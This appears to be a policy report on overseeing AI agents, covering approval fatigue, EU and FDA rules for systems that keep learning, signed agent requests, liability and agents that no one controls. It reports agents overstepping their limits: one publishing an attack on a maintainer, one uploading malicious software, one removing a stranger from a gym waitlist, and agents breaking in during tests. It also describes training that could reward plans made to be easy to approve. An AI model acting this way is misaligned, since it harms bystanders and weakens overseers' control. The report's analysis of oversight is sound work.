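Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the abilities it depends on. An approver has to follow the agent's plan, know the subject well enough to spot a mistake and stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. But someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails.

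Careful review is unrealistic because there is too much material. The Claude Mythos 5 run that uploaded malicious software had nearly 1,900 actions, and spending 30 seconds on each would have taken almost 16 hours. People who face constant approval requests also stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

Research on automation bias finds that people accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before making their own judgment. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

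This is stronger evidence that approvers miss things than that approving makes them worse over time. Much of the evidence on declining skill comes from other kinds of automation, chatbots or people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would follow agent supervisors for months and compare how many errors they catch at the start and the end.

If a developer treats approval as a sign of success when training an agent, a tired reviewer's quick approval becomes a reward. Training could then favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are easy to approve without reading. Reviewers would find less to question, and their approvals would become an even worse guide to the agent's performance. Nobody has shown this whole loop in a deployed agent, although researchers have observed something similar to each step in chatbots.

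Mitchell and colleagues suggest many changes to how people supervise agents. Some aim to make each decision more thoughtful:

- The reviewer records a decision before seeing what the agent recommends.
- The agent asks for approval only for consequential actions, and offers alternatives instead of a single yes-or-no choice.
- The reviewer sees a finished group of related changes together, so that it's possible to judge their combined effect.

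Other measures check or protect the reviewer. An organisation can plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. It can rotate people between jobs and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. It can also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. That last measure would be hard to apply to a personal agent, because its owner is usually both its supervisor and the person it is meant to help.

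These measures have drawbacks. Timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to wait before clicking so that they appear to be reviewing carefully. Users may also dislike being slowed down. Mitchell and colleagues present the measures as options drawn mostly from other research and don't test them together on agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate its results, while people using an agent must authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to authorise steps well. For now, it seems sensible to require approval only for irreversible actions. If a run of 1,900 actions included twenty of these, a reviewer would have time to examine each one properly.

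### Europe's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI that is part of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, in a process called conformity assessment.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The modified system is legally a new one, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the provider must wait for a new certificate, which no provider could do every five hours.

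The Act therefore makes an exception for learning systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a later change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes this as an allowed "update envelope", with the expected shifts in performance defined beforehand.

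It can be hard to tell whether a change falls within the envelope. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that periodically retrains its hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the tool may become slightly less accurate for some groups of applicants. Whether that counts as routine maintenance depends largely on how broadly the provider described future changes at the start. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, so it has a reason and an opportunity to describe future changes broadly.

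A separate rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires providers to minimize the chance that a system's biased results will shape what it later learns from. A hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it selected is a clear case, because it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. The refund agent's results also reinforced its habit, though it's less obvious that generous refunds are "biased". The article doesn't limit how strong such a feedback loop may be or specify how often to check for one.

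None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the exception for planned changes. Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether what an agent learns by itself would count as a design change.

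### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan for future updates along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

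The guidance isn't legally binding, but under it the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, an outside check that Europe's rules lack for most of the listed uses. The changes also have to be fairly definite. The 2024 version of the guidance describes them as "specific, planned" modifications, and its examples include software that examines skin lesions and software that suggests ventilator settings. Such a device has one job, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses or patients' results.

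Even a planned change to a narrow system can have effects outside it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the scores more accurate. The unchanged alarm system now receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on, and may work less well.

### When nobody can list the changes in advance

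A general agent fits neither model well, because there is no obvious limit to what it could learn from the public. The shoe shop's owner, for example, couldn't have told a regulator that the agent might learn to mock the shop across the road.

Europe's rules also depend on comparing a changed system with the one the provider assessed. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually lack this baseline, because nobody assessed them for a particular purpose. An agent may take on a high-risk task, such as sorting job applicants, without anyone deciding to use it for that. The Act makes a company responsible when it changes a system's purpose, a rule that fits poorly when the purpose emerges from the agent's own actions.

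Many general agents could still fall under the high-risk rules. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider genuinely excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough. The provider would then have to decide what counts as part of the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that substantial modification can't be measured unless someone defines the boundary of the agent's running state. The assessed system changes every day if it includes the memory file, but leaving the file out means the agent can become much less safe while the system stays legally unchanged.

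Akhtyamov suggests describing the process of change instead of each result. A provider could document which parts of the agent may change, which kinds of edit the software may make and which tests every edit must pass. That works for the lender because its edits, such as raising a threshold or removing a reason to flag someone, come from a short list. An agent that writes its own instructions in ordinary language has no such list.

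For that kind of agent, a plan could specify what must stay the same, such as the spending cap, the people the agent may contact, the sources it may learn from, the tests it must repeat with its memory included, and the result that would trigger a rollback. This would be close to existing practice, since the FDA's format already has a place for testing and update procedures. But a regulator that approved such a plan would know much less about the agent's future behaviour than it does about a skin lesion detector's, because the tests would cover only the dangers someone had thought of.

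Regulators haven't settled on an approach. The EU's amended AI Act lists the kinds of system an assessment body can be qualified to examine, but the list names agentic AI only within a catch-all code for emerging technologies, which doesn't explain how to examine such systems. Akhtyamov notes that US banking regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, saying they would first ask for information on the subject.

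## How to identify agents online, stop them and hold someone responsible

The people an agent contacts can't see the safeguards its operator has set up. When the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on a matplotlib maintainer, he couldn't tell who ran it or whom to ask to switch it off. Companies and courts that encounter an agent have similar problems, though each needs different information.

| Who | What they need to know | What could tell them | What they still wouldn't know |
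|---|---|---|---|
| A website | Whether a visitor is an agent, and whose | A signed request | Whether the visit is harmless |
| A platform | Which account holder answers for the agent | A label linked to a verified account | Whether other accounts hide agents |
| A payment firm | Who authorised the payment, and up to what limit | A delegated credential | Whether someone tricked the agent |
| A person who gets an email | That an AI wrote it, who runs it and how to make it stop | A disclosure with a contact address | Whether anyone reads the complaints |
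| A court | Who started the agent, what it did and why | Activity records | Anything the operator didn't record |

### One signed request, step by step

Websites usually recognise bots by their internet address and the name their software sends. Any bot can copy another's name, and customers of the same cloud company may share addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead. Their draft is for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

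Signing uses two linked keys. The agent's provider keeps a private key that makes signatures and publishes a public key that can only check them. Suppose the shoe shop's agent wants to read a trade fair's list of exhibitors.

1. The provider publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent adds three headers, or lines of extra information, to its request. One gives the address of the key, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one contains the signature.
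3. The trade fair's server downloads the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy.
4. The server uses the key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a part that the signature covers.
5. If the signature is valid, the server can treat the key's address as the visitor's name. It can check how earlier visitors with that name behaved, then send the page, limit further requests or refuse.

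The trade fair now knows that it is dealing with the same party as last week. But Meunier and Major note that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent. It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission. A blocked provider can also set up a new address. Tenner, the agent with $4.75, got a working internet name from a free service, so a new identity may cost nothing. Websites could trust new addresses less, but that would also hold back honest newcomers.

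The draft lets an agent sign little more than the website's name and the key's address. If an agent signs only that much, someone who intercepts the request could attach the signature to a different request to the same site until it expires, for example to post a comment instead of reading a page. Agents can prevent this by signing more of the request, but the draft doesn't require them to. It recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

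### When an agent does not sign

A website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but it must first detect that the visitor is an agent. An agent that works through its owner's logged-in browser can look just like the owner. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that businesses may struggle to tell the two apart when people share their passwords with agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

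Signing is voluntary, so agents need a reason to do it. Suppose websites detect and block 60% of the agents that pretend to be people, but admit only 30% of those that sign. An agent that pretends to be a person gets in 40% of the time, so it does better than one that signs. If websites admitted half of the signed agents, signing would be the better choice. An agent could learn from experience which option gets it in more often.

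Signing also reduces privacy, because websites could use the signature to link an agent's visits. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much it accepts, without tying a request to a particular sender. This protects honest users, but it would presumably make it harder for someone with a complaint to identify the sender.

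The standard for signed requests is unfinished. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth) Group history* (2025), the group working on it started in October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication method by the end of April 2026, but Meunier and Major's version from September 2026 is still a working draft. Minutes from the IETF (2025) show that several participants at a November 2025 meeting asked the group to define the problem first. One warned that anyone could host someone else's public key at their own address. The September draft requires websites to store each key with the address it came from, so that they don't credit a request to an address that never published the key.

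### Giving an agent permission without a password

A delegated credential is a digital permit that lets an agent do certain things for its user. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a framework in which people can limit an agent's permissions while keeping a clear chain of accountability. For example, a shoe shop's owner could let the agent publish posts but not change the account's password, and could cancel the permit without affecting their own login. The platform's records would show that the agent had acted on the owner's behalf, rather than only the owner's name.

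Many agents use simple credentials that work for whoever holds them. NIST points out that people often leave these unprotected in settings files, logs and text files like those where OpenClaw agents keep their memories. A newer method requires the agent to prove that it has a private key, so a stolen credential doesn't work without the key. Other proposed standards would let a credential cover one specific transaction, or ensure that an agent passes on only part of its authority when it gives work to another agent.

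Even an agent that stays within its permit can behave badly. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an assistant whose owner asked it to book a gym class in August. It booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow and removed another person from the waiting list, which moved its owner up a place. The owner was entitled to let an agent book classes, but the gym's software should have stopped it from removing someone else.

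Activity records matter most after something goes wrong. For an agent that learns, they would need to include the model version, instructions and memory at the time of each action, because all of these may change before anyone complains. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invite suggestions on how to make such records tamper-proof and link them to a person's approval, but they don't offer a solution.

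### The standards work starts inside companies

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is a non-binding program that began in February. Its three parts are voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity.

Booth and colleagues' paper, which is part of this initiative, focuses on agents that businesses run on their own systems and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. That is a reasonable place to start, because a company can control its own agents, but it doesn't help someone who gets an email from a stranger's agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. In November 2026 the project to demonstrate the ideas was still only planned. An official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital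 IDs for AI Agents* (2026) said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for identifying its own AI agents.

An Australian framework from August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, deals more directly with agents that leave their own organisation. It sorts deployments by how much shared authority exists over the agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop any of them.
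- Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules in a shared setting such as a marketplace, and none can control the others' agents directly.
- In open environments, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

The framework's main point is that an organisation has less control at each step and must rely more on shared rules and public infrastructure. An agent on the open internet is at the last step, where that control is weakest. The framework identifies who could act on each risk, but it lists agent identity standards as one of the things still missing and makes no policy recommendations. It also mostly covers how agents deal with each other, not with people.

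### Disclosure laws and platform rules

Laws that require bots to identify themselves tend to be narrow. California's law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it may not cover an agent that attacks someone's reputation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. Neither law requires the agent to name its operator.

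US law on commercial email predates AI agents but is more useful here. It requires emails to include a postal address and a way to opt out. It should cover an agent's offer to check facts for $20, but a plea for a donation may not count as commercial.

Older property laws may be little help to people who want an agent to stop emailing them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2003 California case in which Intel tried to stop a man from sending mass emails to its employees. The court rejected the company's trespass claim because the messages hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. A similar claim against an agent that is merely annoying would probably fail for the same reason.

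Platforms can set stricter rules than the law. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms, and that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. In March 2026, Wikipedia banned TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that had been editing and creating articles. Volunteers spotted it quickly, and it admitted it was an AI.

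Some software projects accept AI-assisted code but hold a person responsible for it. The Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants, for example, doesn't let an AI sign off on code. A person has to review the code and certify that the project may use it. The project therefore always has someone to hold responsible, and it doesn't need to detect whether an AI wrote the code. But the rule depends on that person being honest and reading what they sign.

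### Who can actually stop an agent

A person can block an agent's emails and a website can block its address, but the agent can keep operating elsewhere. To stop it completely, someone has to persuade its operator to shut it down or cut off something the agent needs.

If the operator doesn't answer, someone can complain to the platform where the agent has an account, its email provider or the company that hosts its server. Network owners usually publish an address for reporting abuse. A payment firm can freeze the agent's account, and the model's developer can refuse to run the model for it. Each of these companies may also know something about the customer. Banks have to check their customers' identities, but a free email service may have only a false name.

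Hosting companies have little reason to investigate complaints carefully. A small customer pays a few dollars a month, so closing the account is cheaper than finding out who is right. Complaints are therefore an effective way to stop a harmful agent, but also a way to attack a competitor's useful one. It would help if a host could pause an agent, preserve its files and give the operator a few days to respond. Deleting the files could destroy evidence of what the agent had learned.

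An agent that runs an open-weight model and pays in cryptocurrency doesn't depend on the model's developer or a payment firm, but it still needs a hosting provider unless it uses hijacked computers.

### The operator normally answers for the agent

The law generally treats software as a tool, so the person or company that uses it is responsible for what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. US law also recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf, even if nobody read the terms.

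Pattison and colleagues compare AI agents to human agents such as brokers, who owe the people they represent loyalty, care and obedience. The comparison helps explain what an AI agent owes its user, but it is less helpful when the agent harms someone else. If a human broker goes beyond their instructions, a victim may be able to sue the broker. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay damages, so if its operator could avoid liability by saying "I didn't authorise that", the victim might have nobody to sue.

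Treating the agent as a tool doesn't make the operator pay for everything. Many claims depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. US courts sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 case, in which skipping a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent publishes 100 posts a month, and reading them all would take five hours, worth $150. If there is a 0.1% chance each month that a post does $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $50, so the operator can reasonably skip the reading. If the agent learns that insults attract replies and the chance rises to 1%, the expected loss becomes $500. The operator is now negligent without having changed anything. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that reading the posts would prevent the harm.)

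Criminal law is harder to apply. The main US law against hacking covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. An operator who asked an agent to fix software bugs and never imagined it would break into a server may not have had that intent, even if they were careless.

### When responsibility is unclear

An anonymous operator is still legally responsible, but the victim has to find them. In the US, the victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform or host to hand over its records. This takes time and money, and the records may not identify the operator. Suing over a defamatory blog post may cost more than the victim could recover. Requiring hosts to verify the identities of people who run agents would make operators easier to find, but it would also expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone running an agent that monitors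 a government.

Agents that learn from strangers raise a different problem, because the operator may never have chosen the behaviour that caused the harm. Someone who deliberately plants a false memory shares the blame, but may be hard to find. The customers who gave high ratings for refunds in Shao and colleagues' simulation did nothing wrong. Only the operator decided to let the agent learn from the public and could have limited what it learned. Ten years after Tay, it's also hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

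An investigator could test whether learning caused an agent's harmful behaviour by running the same model and instructions with and without the agent's memory. If the harmful behaviour appears only with the memory, the learning probably caused it. This test works only if someone saved the memory before it changed again.

When many operators use the same model, its developer may be the only one able to fix a fault. Suppose the fault makes each of 10,000 operators' agents cost one bystander $100. Few people would sue over $100, so no operator has much reason to change anything, although the total loss is $1 million. Holding the developer responsible would give it a reason to fix the model once for all of them. But the developer didn't write MJ Rathbun's personality file or decide to let that agent post without review. A fault is more likely to be the developer's if the model behaves the same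 way under other operators' instructions.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and tells courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not damaged reputation, and it exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. Someone insulted by a hobbyist's agent would have to rely on other laws.

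An agent with no operator left is the hardest case. The person who released it should remain responsible, or anyone could escape liability by throwing away the password. If that person has died or can't be found, a court can't order anyone to pay, and the agent's host probably has the best chance of stopping it. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that there is very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system and preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage, but neither would compensate people the agent had already harmed. Compensation would require money set aside beforehand, such as insurance or a deposit operators pay before releasing an agent.

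### Incident reports and investigations in 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean roughly what most people call "AI". It recommends that organisations set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

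The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Those limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have written them down. But the advice counts an attacker's instruction as an instruction. If a stranger tricks an agent into leaking invoices, the leak isn't primarily a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. When an agent learns from the public, staff would have to work out whether the feedback was hostile before they could classify what happened, but the person harmed needs to be told either way.

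Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. A reporting channel depends on victims knowing that something has happened and whose agent was responsible. DseWiki's moderators, for example, had no obvious way to tell that OpenAI's agents had made the edits. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification.

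US states have begun to investigate. By early September 2026, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the attack on Hugging Face, according to Tuquero. He and 14 other attorneys general also asked the company to preserve documents and other evidence. A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The hardest questions about responsibility don't arise here, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents.

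Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over access by its agents, which shop on Amazon for users who have accounts there. A court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, and Pattison and colleagues see in it an emerging rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Another order in March 2026 temporarily allowed the agents to continue. If the rule survives, an honest agent that identifies itself could be easier to exclude, which would weaken the case for signing.

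### Could the agent itself be responsible?

A company is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, making them "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission didn't adopt the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

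The best argument for giving agents legal personhood concerns those with no operator. If such an agent had to register, hold insurance and keep money in reserve, its victims would have someone to sue and a fund to pay them. But the law could also protect victims without personhood, by requiring whoever releases an agent to provide the insurance and reserves. Personhood could also shield the people behind an agent from liability. An operator could give an agent $50, let it take risks and collect the profits, while a victim who won in court would get at most the $50.

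If an agent were a legal person, it would also be hard to say which of its copies counted as that person. If an agent makes ten copies and one of them cheats a customer, a court would have to decide whether the other nine owed anything. The agent could move its money to a copy before the judgment. Companies use similar tricks, but their directors are people whom a court can fine or imprison.

Someone might achieve much the same result without a new law. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write rules that give software control of it, and then leave the company. Courts haven't settled whether this would work.

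### Should such agents exist at all?

In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and making a system more capable does not by itself make up for this. In one of their examples, US computers falsely reported a Soviet missile attack in 1980, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems, a human check that a fully autonomous system would not have had.

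Pattison and colleagues reply that they want agents to work within limits set by their users, prove who they are and have a duty to act in their users' interests, rather than have unlimited autonomy. They also think the important question now is whether platforms should admit agents, not whether to build them. Their reply doesn't address part of Mitchell's argument, because an agent can ignore well-defined limits, as the break-ins during tests showed. But a ban would be hard to define and enforce. Many agents can already write and run code, so lawmakers would have to decide where full autonomy begins, and nobody could recall the open-weight models that people have downloaded.

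Pattison and colleagues argue that if users may do something themselves, such as compare prices on a website, they should usually be able to have an agent do it, just as they may choose their own browser or use a screen reader. Agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers and personal assistants. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to prevent specific harms, using the mildest measure that works. They could still keep agents out of places meant for people, such as support groups.

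Websites object that agents cost them money. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may create 20 times as much traffic as a person, and agents don't look at adverts. Websites also worry that companies gathering training data would pose as users' agents. By one estimate, these companies' scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. Pattison and colleagues would let websites charge for or limit costly visits and block any agent that doesn't identify itself, but they don't think protecting advertising income justifies a ban.

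Their proposal works less well for agents that learn. They argue that an agent gains nothing for itself by visiting a website, and that collecting training data for its developer during the visit would exceed its authority. But a developer that retrains its model on live use, as Cursor does, may benefit from every visit. The proposal would have to distinguish learning that serves the user from learning that serves the developer. It also covers users and platforms more fully than bystanders. An agent could identify itself properly, serve its user loyally and still send a stranger an unwanted email.

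Some builders want agents that no owner controls. The best argument for this is that people could trust such agents more. If TEE_HEE's makers couldn't post in its name, its readers could be surer that the words came from the AI. People who rely on an agent to hold money or run a market might also prefer that no owner could change its rules or take the money. Automaton's makers add that an agent that has to earn the money it needs to keep running will last only if people find it useful.

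But earning money doesn't prove that an agent is useful, since fraud and begging can also pay. A builder can keep an owner from interfering with an agent without making the agent impossible to stop, as with TEE_HEE. The builder could go further and let an independent group pause the agent, but not spend its money or speak for it. That would preserve most of what makes such an agent trustworthy and give the people it harmed someone to ask for help.
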